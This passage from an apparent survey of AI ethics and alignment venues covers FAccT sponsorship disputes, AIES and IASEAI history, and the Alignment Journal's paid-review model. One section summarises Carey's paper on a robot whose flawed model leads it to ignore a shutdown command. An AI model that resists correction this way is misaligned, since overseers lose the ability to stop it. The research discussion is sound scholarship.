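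Wilson and colleagues disclosed all this in the published paper and wrote that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or the results. Young and colleagues acknowledge the disclosure but doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the program had failed. FAccT's reviewers may not have known about the money, because the conference did not then require full funding disclosures during review. Reviewers also judge papers without seeing the authors' names, which protects authors from prejudice but can hide a conflict of interest.

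Young and colleagues also say that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance to market its product as "independently audited". The company web page they cite is dated May 2020, the year before the paper appeared at FAccT, so Pymetrics seems to have been advertising the audit already, though acceptance at a respected conference would still have helped.

One paper with a conflict of interest does not prove that companies have captured the conference. The medical reviews compared many sponsored studies with independent ones, and Young and colleagues offer no such comparison for FAccT. They also mention a paper on the dangers of large language models that, by their account, Google tried to suppress. FAccT published it in 2021, when Google's subsidiary DeepMind was among the conference's sponsors, so the sponsors evidently could not keep it out. Young and colleagues disclosed a social connection with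 the founder of a Pymetrics competitor as a possible source of bias in their own work.

They demanded that FAccT lead the ACM in creating a public register of research funding, because many researchers don't know who ultimately pays for their department. They also wanted the conference to give far more places to activists and advocates, perhaps a majority. Finally, they wanted it to stage open disagreements, with debates in the programme and CRAFT sessions in the main conference, so that publishing a company's paper next to a critic's would no longer look like agreement.

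### Sponsors and the rules for them

By then the organisers were arguing among themselves about money. For the 2022 conference they let the steering committee vote on proposed sponsors, and it turned down Google and Meta. The executive committee later commissioned a review of the policy. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) published the 2022 accounts in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, an unusually frank step for a conference.

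Sponsors gave $365,000, and companies gave 71% of that sum. Sponsorship made up nearly half of the conference's income. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. The committee had rejected Google as a sponsor but accepted DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledge that such votes may penalize whichever company has been in the news and spare similar ones.

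They recommend keeping corporate sponsors, under stricter rules. Their first argument is that the money lets poorer people attend. In 2022 the conference spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants, slightly more than it collected in registration fees. They put the cost of essentials such as the venue and streaming at $386,500, about $200,000 more than the fees brought in. The items they list add up to $336,500, which makes the gap about $150,000. A grant from the ACM could have covered either gap that year, but the grant was about to end.

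They also compare sponsorship to a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is weak because a company cannot stop paying tax when it dislikes what the government says. Their point about foundations is better. Young and colleagues had treated corporate money as the problem, but many foundations are funded by fortunes made in industry and invest in the same companies. If FAccT relied on foundations alone, it would also compete for grants with campaign groups that have no other source of income.

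The review makes 22 recommendations, including that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of the sponsorship money and that committee members should not vote on a company that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research by then, and the review notes his own conflict of interest.

FAccT's current *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or committees. Their money goes into a general fund, and FAccT states that accepting it does not mean endorsing the sponsor. If at least two members of the steering committee object to a sponsor, the committee votes. The organisers share the projected budget at a public meeting during the conference and the final figures on the conference's Slack channel. This is less open than the online accounts the review asked for. For $75,000, a sponsor gets its logo on display, eight free places and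 access to a list of participants who have agreed to share their contact details.

These rules deal with money, but companies also have influence through their employees. Microsoft gave $5,000 in 2022, less than any other sponsor, yet it lists 17 accepted papers, a keynote and nine steering committee members at that conference. A year later, Barocas and Hildebrandt counted seven Microsoft researchers among the committee's 72 members and proposed a limit of two from any organisation. A ban on corporate sponsors would not have affected any of these researchers. Such influence is also hard to judge as harmful or not, because some of them helped to create the field. Chouldechova, for instance, had joined Microsoft Research and sat on the executive committee.

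### The conference in 2025 and 2026

FAccT met in Athens in June 2025 and in Montréal in June 2026. It accepted 218 of 812 submissions (27%) for Athens, according to FAccT (2025), and 325 of 985 (33%) for Montréal, according to FAccT (2026). The Montréal total is nineteen times the number of papers accepted in 2018.

In 2026 the programme chairs let some authors revise and resubmit a paper, as a journal would. This may partly explain the higher acceptance rate. The change should particularly suit lawyers and philosophers. When the chairs announced it, they called it an experiment and warned that it might not work perfectly at first.

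The call for 2026 invites legal, philosophical, sociological and critical research alongside algorithms and statistics. Leiden University's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025) reports that two legal scholars at the Athens meeting interpreted the term "vulnerability" in the European Union's AI Act. Hindi (2025), in *ACM FAccT 2025*, lists a study that found nonbinary, transgender and disabled Americans have more negative attitudes to AI than others. In Montréal, researchers from the UT Austin School of Information covered how organisations adopt open-source AI and who has power in the AI supply chain.

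People at FAccT still discuss what the conference is for. A 2025 CRAFT session, *Taking Stock at FAccT*, built on the study by Laufer and colleagues. Its organisers asked participants how well the conference brings academics, activists and policymakers together.

Some FAccT work would also fit a safety venue. SAIL, Stanford's AI laboratory, had a paper at the Athens conference on why language models cannot safely replace therapists. The paper found that the models express stigma and respond inappropriately. AAAI's 2027 alignment track covers research on people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so its reviewers might well have accepted it too.

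## AIES and IASEAI, two conferences for safety and ethics together

AAAI and the ACM started a conference on AI, ethics and society, known as AIES, in February 2018, the same month that fairness researchers held their first independent conference. The AIES organisers wanted papers on fairness and on how to control machines as capable as people. In 2025, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) covered both topics at a conference for governments as well as researchers.

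### Four chairs from four fields

AIES followed a series of three AAAI workshops that began in Austin. In its first call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the organisers argued that only people from many disciplines working together could deal with problems such as bias and lost jobs. They wanted to discuss these problems "in a scientific context" and required every paper to take a scientific approach. The twelve topics included fairness and the workforce, but also "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI".

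Four programme chairs were each responsible for one field: Jason Furman, an economist who had advised President Obama, for jobs; Gary Marchant for law; Huw Price for philosophy; and Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, for AI. Registration sold out at over 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

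People who worried about advanced AI were well represented at the first AIES. Its programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Vincent Müller on the programme committee. The sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, alongside IBM and DeepMind. The conference opened in New Orleans with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". One panellist, Peter Stone, had also been on AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009.

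The organisers made researchers from different disciplines listen to each other. In each one-hour session, four authors spoke for ten minutes each and then sat on a twenty-minute panel. Furman, the economist, chaired the sessions on value alignment and on bias. Economics had an invited talk on jobs but no session of papers.

The two papers that won the best paper award were equally different in subject. One presented a way to display what happens inside a learning system so that people can follow its decisions. In the other, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the risks of describing AI development as a race between countries.

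### A robot with a mistake in its model

Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" was the clearest example of a long-term safety paper in 2018. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to do what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. Such a robot seems to have a good reason to stop when commanded, because the command means it is probably doing something the person dislikes.

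Suppose a robot is about to clear a scientist's laboratory bench. It estimates an 80% chance that clearing the bench is worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that it would ruin an experiment, which is worth −20. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the robot starts. The scientist shouts "stop", which she would do only if there were an experiment on the bench. Carrying on now has an expected value of −20 and stopping has a value of 0, so the robot stops.

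But suppose the programmers forgot that a bench might hold an experiment. The robot is then certain that clearing the bench is worth 10. Its model contains no possibility in which the scientist would be right to object, so the robot carries on when she shouts.

Carey argued that this kind of error can remove a robot's reason to obey. He wanted shutdown to depend on a small component that the programmers had checked, so that shutdown would still work if they had made a mistake elsewhere. His argument continued the Austin workshop's work on corrigibility and turned one of the opening panel's worries into something a reviewer could check.

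### From algorithms to people

AIES grew slowly at first. It received 162 submissions for 2018 and 237 for 2023, then 748 for the Madrid meeting in October 2025, according to AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025). The popularity of chatbots is the obvious explanation for the jump. The programme chairs accepted 238 papers, or 32%, compared with 38% in 2018. In their welcome message, the general chairs call this the most competitive selection so far, although the acceptance rate was lower in 2023, at 29%. The 2025 proceedings run to almost 3,000 pages, by the page counts in AAAI (2025), compared with fewer than 400 for 2018.

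The table sorts papers from both years by their main contribution, judging by their titles. A paper is technical if it offers a method, a formal model, a dataset or a test of an AI system. It is legal if it is about laws, regulation or government strategy, and social if it studies people, organisations or society. It is philosophical if it is about a moral concept, argument or principle. The 2018 figures cover all 57 papers in the proceedings, as listed in dblp's *AIES 2018*. The 2025 figures cover the 129 regular papers on the programme for the first two of the three days.

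| Type | 2018 | 2025 | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 34 (60%) | 53 (41%) | An audit of language models for prejudice against disabled people |
| Philosophical | 10 (18%) | 19 (15%) | "Moral Agents Unlike Us" |
| Legal | 8 (14%) | 11 (9%) | The withdrawal of the European Union's AI liability directive |
| Social | 5 (9%) | 46 (36%) | What people who stutter want from the companies that collect speech data |

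Titles are rough evidence, and many papers could go in more than one row. But the increase in the social share from 2018 to 2025 is probably real, because reversing it would require moving about 35 of the 46 papers.

AIES began with mostly technical papers, but their share has fallen, which is the opposite of what this history might suggest. The share of philosophy papers has hardly changed. Much of the growth came from social scientists and from computer scientists who had started to study people.

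Many of the social papers are empirical. In 2018, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad gave an invited talk on the Moral Machine, an online game in which about 3 million people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In 2025, Rahwan co-authored a paper, listed as social in the table, with experimental evidence that people accept lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation.

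The call for papers has also changed. The 2018 call required a scientific approach. AIES's 2026 call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), welcomes "empirical, normative, participatory, critical, and technical work" and asks authors to be explicit about their methods. Papers may now be ten pages instead of six, which gives lawyers and philosophers more room, and reviewers no longer see the authors' names.

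The choice of reviewers may matter more than the wording of a call for papers, because reviewers help decide what counts as progress in the field. The committee grew from 44 people in 2018 to 690 in 2025. For 2026 the organisers advertised for reviewers on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, many of whose members are social scientists. The notice, AoIR's *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, opens with the question "Who decides what counts as progress in AI, Ethics, and Society?"

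None of this shows that AIES changed anyone's methods, since the social scientists may simply have become interested in AI when everyone else did.

AIES has let authors print only a one-page abstract since 2018, but this option did less to bring the disciplines together than the organisers might have hoped. Only four of the 57 papers in the first proceedings are one-page abstracts, and three of those are technical. The option also let authors present work they had already published elsewhere, and some of the computer scientists may have used it for that.

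### Did the long-term safety papers leave?

Even in the 2018 proceedings, only Carey's paper has a title that plainly concerns a machine that resists correction, though several others dealt with AI races, accidents and strategy. In 2025, none of the 129 titles mentions superintelligence, shutdown or loss of control. The third day included a session on risk management, so one or two papers may still have addressed these subjects.

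The word "alignment" was still in use, but the emphasis had changed. Seven of the 129 titles are about aligning AI with people's values or expectations, and most of these concern how a system could respect people who disagree. One session was called "Alignment with Whom?". Carey had assumed that the robot should satisfy its user, and asked whether it would listen.

By then, researchers who worked on Carey's kind of question could publish elsewhere. Russell, who had reviewed for the first AIES, co-wrote the paper on off switches in AAAI's 2025 alignment track. That track suited a computer science student with a theorem better than AIES did, with its audience of lawyers and sociologists.

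The organisers seem to want these papers back. The 2025 AIES call mentioned control and safety only in a list with governance, regulation and security. For the 2026 meeting, in Malmö from 12 to 14 October, they added "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" as a separate topic. The call has about thirty topics, including "Critique, resistance, and refusal". Whether safety researchers responded will only be clear from the accepted papers.

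### Russell's association

IASEAI grew out of diplomacy that included a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Momentum towards cooperation then stalled, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian network that has since joined the association. In May 2024, Russell became chair of a steering committee that aimed to give civil society a voice on safe and ethical AI. The founders registered IASEAI as a non-profit in November 2024, and Russell is its president.

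The first IASEAI conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, just before the next AI summit in the same city. Attendance was free but by invitation only. People applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

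The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. That figure probably includes non-researchers, since *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, an account by the German AI research centre DFKI, describes participants from politics, civil society and industry as well as universities.

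The speakers at IASEAI's 2025 conference came from both safety and ethics. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about losing control of AI. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a paper for the first AIES on removing bias from learning systems, also spoke, as did Kate Crawford, a critic of the AI industry. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an IASEAI affiliate.

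IASEAI's selection was lighter than that of AIES, at least for some submissions. For AIES 2026, authors submitted complete papers in May and waited eight weeks for a decision. AIMII, a workshop on manipulation at the second IASEAI conference, asked for poster and short-talk proposals by 10 January and promised answers within a week. It is unclear whether IASEAI publishes the papers from its main conference in a permanent record, which a doctoral student would want to know before choosing it over AIES.

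One funder, the Future of Life Institute, has paid for a good deal of this. Just before the first conference, it recommended a grant of $1.85 million to IASEAI for general support (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025). It recommended another $1.95 million in July 2026, according to its second grant notice. Together, the two grants are more than half of what the institute planned to give all 37 projects in its first grant programme in 2015.

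IASEAI does not seem to have announced a date for a 2027 conference, though the second grant suggests it has the money for one. The question Young and colleagues asked about technology companies at FAccT also applies to the Future of Life Institute, which made the grants, campaigns on AI policy and has views about what such research should conclude. There is no evidence that the institute has influenced the choice of speakers.

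### What the researchers presented

The first conference had over 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Hinton, who spoke by video, wanted scientists to agree on whether AI understands language as people do. He thought it does, because a language model works out what words mean from their context and reconstructs what it has learned, much as human memory does. He added that AI systems can share what they learn far faster than people can, which he found "very scary". That concern doesn't depend on whether AI understands anything, since machines could share skills quickly either way.

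Evi Micha gave a more technical talk, on how developers train language models with people's ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use the comparisons to give each answer a reward. They commonly assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

Micha showed that this model violates basic principles of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, and proposed new rules.

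For example, suppose five people compare three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, each answer appears in ten comparisons.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Preferred to A by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – |
| B | 7 | 2 of 5 people |
| C | 2 | 2 of 5 people |

When every pair comes up equally often, the model gives the highest reward to the answer with the most wins, which is B. When best fitted to these comparisons, it predicts a 58% chance that a person will prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the model trains the system to give B.

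This may be reasonable, since B is nobody's last choice, while two people out of five like A least. A developer has to decide whether to follow the majority or avoid answers that a minority strongly dislikes. The mathematics can't determine that choice, just as Chouldechova's formula couldn't determine which errors a court should equalise.

At the second conference, Kevin Baum and four colleagues presented GRACE, a design for keeping an AI agent within moral limits. One module holds logical rules about which actions are permissible and learns them from the feedback of a "moral instructor", usually a person. A second module lets the agent choose the most effective of the permitted actions, and a third checks that the agent complies. The team used an AI therapy assistant as its example.

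The design resembles the Andersons' programs, which learned ethical principles from the judgements of ethicists, except that it wraps the rules around an agent that someone else may have trained. It shares their weakness, because the rules can be no better than the instructor. Machine ethics never got a regular venue of its own, but this work appeared at a conference on safety. Baum had also argued for the subject at AIES a few months earlier, in a paper with Marija Slavkovik on the problem of combining moral views, so at least some people evidently find both conferences useful.

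### Ten points for governments

The association also wants to change policy, and says so in its mission statement. At the end of the first conference it issued a ten-point call to action, which included recognising the significance of recent developments in AI, preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, and spending more public money on research. The timing was deliberate, and *IASEAI '25* (2025), an account by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, stresses that the call came just ahead of the Paris summit.

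In his opening remarks, Russell said that humanity could have a world with safe and ethical AI or a world with no AI, and that "we are currently pursuing a third option" (Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*). This is a scientist's political judgement, and a reviewer could not evaluate it like a theorem.

The ten points can only partly have come from the research and discussions at the conference, although the Schwartz Reisman Institute gives these as their source. Micha's result, for example, has no bearing on how much governments should spend, and two days is a short time to turn 40 talks into a programme. The organisers presumably arrived with a good idea of what they wanted to say.

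Still, the two activities help each other. Officials are more likely to listen to an association whose conference includes serious research, and a researcher who presents at the OECD or UNESCO may meet people who write rules. Baum and his colleagues held a workshop on human oversight of AI at the second conference. It brought together lawyers and computer scientists, an audience few machine learning conferences would attract, to discuss what European law should mean by the term.

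The advocacy creates problems for the science. People who think the danger is small may not apply to a conference that ends with a call to act against it, and the organisers chose participants partly from statements of interest. If such people stay away, agreement among the participants is weaker evidence for governments than it seems. The request for more research money is also awkward, since many participants would benefit from it.

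Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, showed how a researcher can advise governments without overstating what is known. On a panel in 2025, she said that nobody yet knew which limits and standards to impose on AI. She concluded that governments should now build the capacity to act once the evidence is available.

AIES has no comparable programme, although individual papers can be just as political. Petter Ericson and Virginia Dignum, the general chairs for 2026, helped write the 2025 paper "AI Policy for Whom? Reclaiming Governance from Capitalist Capture". But a reader who disagrees can submit a reply to the next AIES, and reviewers will judge it without knowing who wrote it.

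### One room, or separate reviewers?

The best reason for a joint venue is that some problems belong to both fields. The three answers in the example above pose a technical problem for the person who fits the rewards and a moral one for the person who chooses the principle. Working alone, the first leaves the moral choice to a default setting, and the second may choose a principle that no training method can satisfy. Carey's robot raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whose command to stop should count.

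There is also a practical reason to address safety and ethics together. If one group tells a minister that AI discriminates today, and another warns that it may escape control in the future, the minister can use each concern as an excuse to ignore the other. Russell's association tries to prevent this by asking for AI that is both safe and ethical.

But a paper needs reviewers who can tell whether it is good. Suppose a specialist approves 80% of the good papers in their field and 20% of the bad ones, while a reviewer from another field can only guess and approves half of each. Suppose also that three reviewers judge each paper independently, and the conference accepts it if at least two approve.

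| Reviewers | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 90% | 10% |
| One specialist and two outsiders | 65% | 35% |

With two outsiders, the conference loses about a third of the good papers and lets in more than three times as many bad ones. Respondents to the FAccT survey had similar worries about interdisciplinary reviewing.

The example assumes specialists make their mistakes independently, and they often don't. Computer scientists who all learned to treat arrest records as a measure of crime would approve the same flawed paper, so a criminologist would be a more useful reviewer than a third computer scientist. Outsiders are most useful for finding assumptions that everyone in a field shares, and least useful for checking proofs.

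A sensible conference would therefore ask specialists whether a paper is correct, and ask one outsider whether its assumptions about the world are true and whether people outside the field can understand it. AIES came close to this in 2018, when it had a chair for each field and promised experts in all the relevant areas. The fields could still meet in joint sessions afterwards, since these require common topics but not a common standard of proof.

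Separate reviewing wouldn't be enough to bring long-term safety research back to AIES, because authors also want credit from their departments, and a computer scientist can still get more of it by publishing at AAAI's main conference. IASEAI avoids that competition if its speakers present work they also publish elsewhere, as Baum's group and others in the field could easily do. It can then bring the two groups together for three days a year, but the quality of their papers will mostly be judged elsewhere.

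## Two journals, AI and Ethics and the Alignment Journal

Springer published the first issue of *AI and Ethics* in 2021. Alignment researchers got their own journal, the *Alignment Journal*, in 2026. Its founders pay reviewers, publish a reviewer's account of each accepted paper, and decline several kinds of work that machine learning conferences now encourage.

### AI and Ethics

The founding editors of *AI and Ethics*, John MacIntyre of the University of Sunderland and Larry Medsker of George Washington University, both came from computing, but they asked mainly for discussion of AI's ethical, regulatory and policy implications. They hoped to reach policymakers and the public as well as academics.

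Two of the journal's better-known articles fit that description. Luke Munn's "The Uselessness of AI Ethics" argues that published ethical principles for AI are too vague to guide anyone and carry no penalty for ignoring them. Jakob Mökander and three co-authors proposed auditing large language models at three levels: the company that develops the model, the model itself, and the products that use it. Neither article reports an experiment. But the Andersons, who built programs, have also published there. These few examples don't show what share of the journal's articles is conceptual, empirical or technical, which would take a count like the one Laufer and colleagues made for FAccT.

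### Preprints and the Alignment Forum

Alignment researchers whose work didn't suit a conference could post a preprint or write for the Alignment Forum, a website that opened in 2018. The forum's founders said that if they had been starting two decades earlier, they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. They chose a forum because they expected peer review there to be faster and more comprehensive.

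Posting on the forum was faster than publishing in a journal, but *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an early proposal posted there, says that forum posts rarely get feedback as deep as a referee's report. The best comments were made in private shared documents, which other readers never saw and newcomers had little chance of joining. One researcher replied that he often worked for months without reading the forum, and then had little motivation to comment on a post that was two months old.

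The proposal also gives examples of work that was hard to get accepted at conferences. One is "Risks from Learned Optimization", which describes how training might produce a system with a goal of its own. Another is "Logical Induction", which describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

Most of the objections to the proposal concerned prestige:

- A journal certifies quality only if people respect it. NeurIPS and AAAI could already do this for safety papers, and a new journal would start with much less standing. One reader had heard safety researchers dismiss a paper because it had appeared in the AGI community's journal.
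- Researchers who published in a specialist journal might cut themselves off from mainstream AI and damage their academic careers.
- People worried about catastrophic risk often choose a subject because academics neglect it, and academics neglect it because it lacks prestige. A journal can't easily confer prestige on work that people chose for this reason.

The proposal's defence was that computer scientists get their credit from conferences, so a journal could accept extended versions of conference papers without hurting anyone's career. One opponent thought the main problem was timing. He expected the case for a journal to improve within about three years, if conferences began rejecting a lot of good safety papers and more safety researchers held posts at leading universities.

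### ILIAD and ODYSSEY

Some researchers first tried a conference, ILIAD, which met at the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024 with about 120 participants. *Announcing ILIAD Theoretical AI Alignment Conference* advertised free tickets, a mathematical focus and sessions that anyone could propose and lead. Two speakers, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, later became editors of the Alignment Journal.

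The organisers wanted to bring together academics and alignment researchers, two groups with a low opinion of each other. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) write in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy and kept reinventing ideas already in the literature. Some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, cared too much about credentials and avoided the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel found a good deal of truth in both views.

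Their first proceedings, of nine workshop papers, took more than eight months, which they called silly. They had randomly assigned each submitting author two other papers to review, so reviewers often judged work outside their expertise.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they aimed to finish reviewing within two months and offered money. According to *Announcing ILIAD2*, the topics included agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is and how it should decide) and scalable oversight. A useful review earned $200, an excellent one earned $400, and the reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper got another $100. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, a paper cost

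2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors afterwards. These response times are weak evidence about the effect of payment, because the reviewers also had a conference deadline and there was no unpaid comparison group. When the organisers described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the arrangement.

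### Complaints about the existing venues

Jess Riedel later founded the Alignment Journal with Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *An Alignment Journal*, which they and colleagues published that April, describes their plans for reviewer payments and other policies. It begins with the problems with the alternatives, which the table summarises as the journal describes them.

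| Venue | What the founders credit it with | What they hold against it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Thorough review, standing with institutions | Slow, expensive and conservative; editors often don't know the alignment literature |
| Machine learning conferences | Prestige, some strong safety papers | Too much weight on short-term capabilities; rushed reviewers with little motivation; little room for work outside computer science |
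| Workshops and symposia | Some high-quality alignment research | Weak filtering, costly to attend, no formal publication for a CV |
| Preprints and forums | Speed, close scrutiny of a few popular papers | Most work gets no expert review, and universities give no credit for reviewing it |

The complaint about conferences is less convincing now that AAAI has an alignment track. But reviewers there expect an evaluation of the proposed approach, so an author may still have trouble getting a purely conceptual paper accepted.

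The founders preferred a journal for practical reasons. Authors can submit whenever they finish, and nobody has to organise an event. Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the authors who submit papers, whereas the founders wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. They also thought, as Vardi had, that deadlines make reviewers careless.

### Who runs the journal, and who pays

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions by consensus. They usually delegate each paper to an action editor, who finds the reviewers and leads the discussion. The managing editors, Riedel and MacKinlay, handle operations and strategy. Seven advisers see the whole process but do not normally handle papers, and some may agree to hear complaints against the editors.

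The senior editors come from several fields. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT also chairs AAAI's alignment track. Kosoy looks for mathematical guarantees about how learning agents behave, Murfet is a mathematician, Andrew Saxe is a theoretical neuroscientist, and Benjamin Van Roy works on reinforcement learning. The other three are Tim Rudner, Jan Kulveit and the philosopher Seth Lazar. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training language models on people's ratings, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

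The Alignment Journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, which also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship, though the founders expect to make the journal an independent non-profit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. According to the journal, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money and NTT Research provided in-kind support.

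A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money in the hope of steering it towards certain topics. A member of the team replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit, though donations from individual employees seemed more acceptable. However, employees of AI companies already sit on the boards, since Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind and Tsimerman works at OpenAI. FAccT also has difficulty keeping clear of company influence.

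### The reviewer abstract

Referees may spend days finding a paper's weak points, but most journals keep their reports private, so readers learn only that the referees approved the paper. Some venues publish the whole discussion, which can make referees less candid and leaves readers to work through disputes that the authors later settled.

As a compromise, the Alignment Journal's founders chose to keep the review discussion confidential but publish each accepted paper with a second abstract by one of the reviewers. At ODYSSEY, the editors suggested 150 to 500 words for this abstract and told reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of giving an overall verdict. Readers should learn from it what the paper claims, how it relates to earlier work, what its limits are and who would benefit from reading it.

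One of the ODYSSEY papers shows the difference between the two abstracts. In "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence", Aryeh Brill studies a model that can use its limited capacity to build circuits that each help with a single task, or circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. His abstract reports that general capabilities appear abruptly once the model reaches a certain size.

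The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, also considers this the most important result. But he adds that nothing in the model learns, because Brill calculates only the best way to divide the capacity. He writes that the paper does not explain why so many general circuits appear suddenly, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. Anyone forecasting the abilities of real systems needs to know about these limitations, and would not learn about them from the author's abstract.

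Another reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned readers of Abram Demski's paper on decision theory that they might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He saw its contribution as a clearer concept of a fair decision problem, meaning one that penalises a way of making decisions only for the decisions it produces. Readers can tell from his review that the paper is more useful to philosophers than to mathematicians looking for new techniques.

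Authors do not have to endorse the reviewer abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if the reviewer or editor won't change something they object to. This protects them from an unfair summary, but it may also soften the criticism, because by then the reviewers and editors have put weeks into the paper and have a reason to compromise. The ODYSSEY organisers had expected conflict over the wording but found very little. Readers of rejected papers, who may need a warning more, get no reviewer abstract.

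Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion. Under the April plan, the journal publishes their names by default once it accepts a paper, and they can choose whether to sign the abstract.

### What a review would earn

The founders expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, more than three times what ODYSSEY had paid. They defended this by comparing it with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce. Their example of a possible scheme has four parts:

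- base pay of $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- double the base pay for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

The table applies this to a paper of 20 pages.

| | Standard review in three weeks | Excellent review in two weeks, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for an excellent review | – | $500 |
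| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

For a paper of this length, the scheme rewards care more than speed. A reviewer gets an extra $300 for finishing in one week and an extra $500 for an excellent review. For a ten-page paper, base pay is $300, so the bonus for an excellent review falls to $300, the same as the speed bonus. For anything shorter, a reviewer who can't earn both bonuses would make more by hurrying. The founders would presumably notice this quickly, and they said they would change the scheme or drop payments if they saw bad effects.

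They conceded several other risks:

- Editors on a budget may prefer short papers. The founders think this can be appropriate, because long papers take more of a reviewer's time, but they may need to set a limit on the pages that count.
- Reviewers may argue about whether their work was excellent, or suspect that the editor pays more for a favourable report.
- Editors may be generous to their friends.
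- Other academics may see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
- Some people cannot accept payment, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories, and foreign students on certain visas. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, which is a weaker incentive.

The suspicion about favourable reports is probably the most serious of these for a new journal. An editor has a good deal of influence if they have recruited the reviewer, want papers to publish and decide what the review is worth. The founders suggested letting authors or the other reviewers help judge the quality of a review, but authors may well prefer a reviewer who liked their paper.

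Besides paying reviewers, the journal tries to find good ones by announcing the papers it sends for review and letting anyone volunteer. Volunteers are likely to care about the subject, and the forum was good at attracting such people. However, the announcements also let readers work out which papers the journal later rejected, which may deter some authors.

### Reviewers and AI

The founders do not plan to ban reviewers or authors from using language models, because they could not enforce it. They plan to use AI to find errors that an editor can quickly check, and to suggest reviewers from other fields. They may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for about $30, but reviewers would see it only after writing their own reports, so that it does not shape their first opinion.

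AAAI tried something similar on a much larger scale for its 2026 conference, where 22,977 papers each received one AI review without a score. According to the Alignment Journal's summary of the follow-up survey, which had 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with a particularly large gap in finding technical errors. But only 13.8% of reviewers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. The AI reviews were typically weak at judging a paper's novelty and significance. This suggests that AI could help the Alignment Journal check whether a paper is correct, but people would still have to decide whether it is worth publishing.

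### What the journal accepts

The journal's stated aim is to address the problem of designing a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. Its editors use three criteria:

- *Correctness.* The proofs, methods and arguments must be sound, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.
- *Insight.* The article must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score does not generally do this. The result need not be new, so a good synthesis can qualify.
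- *Value.* For at least some alignment researchers, the article should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

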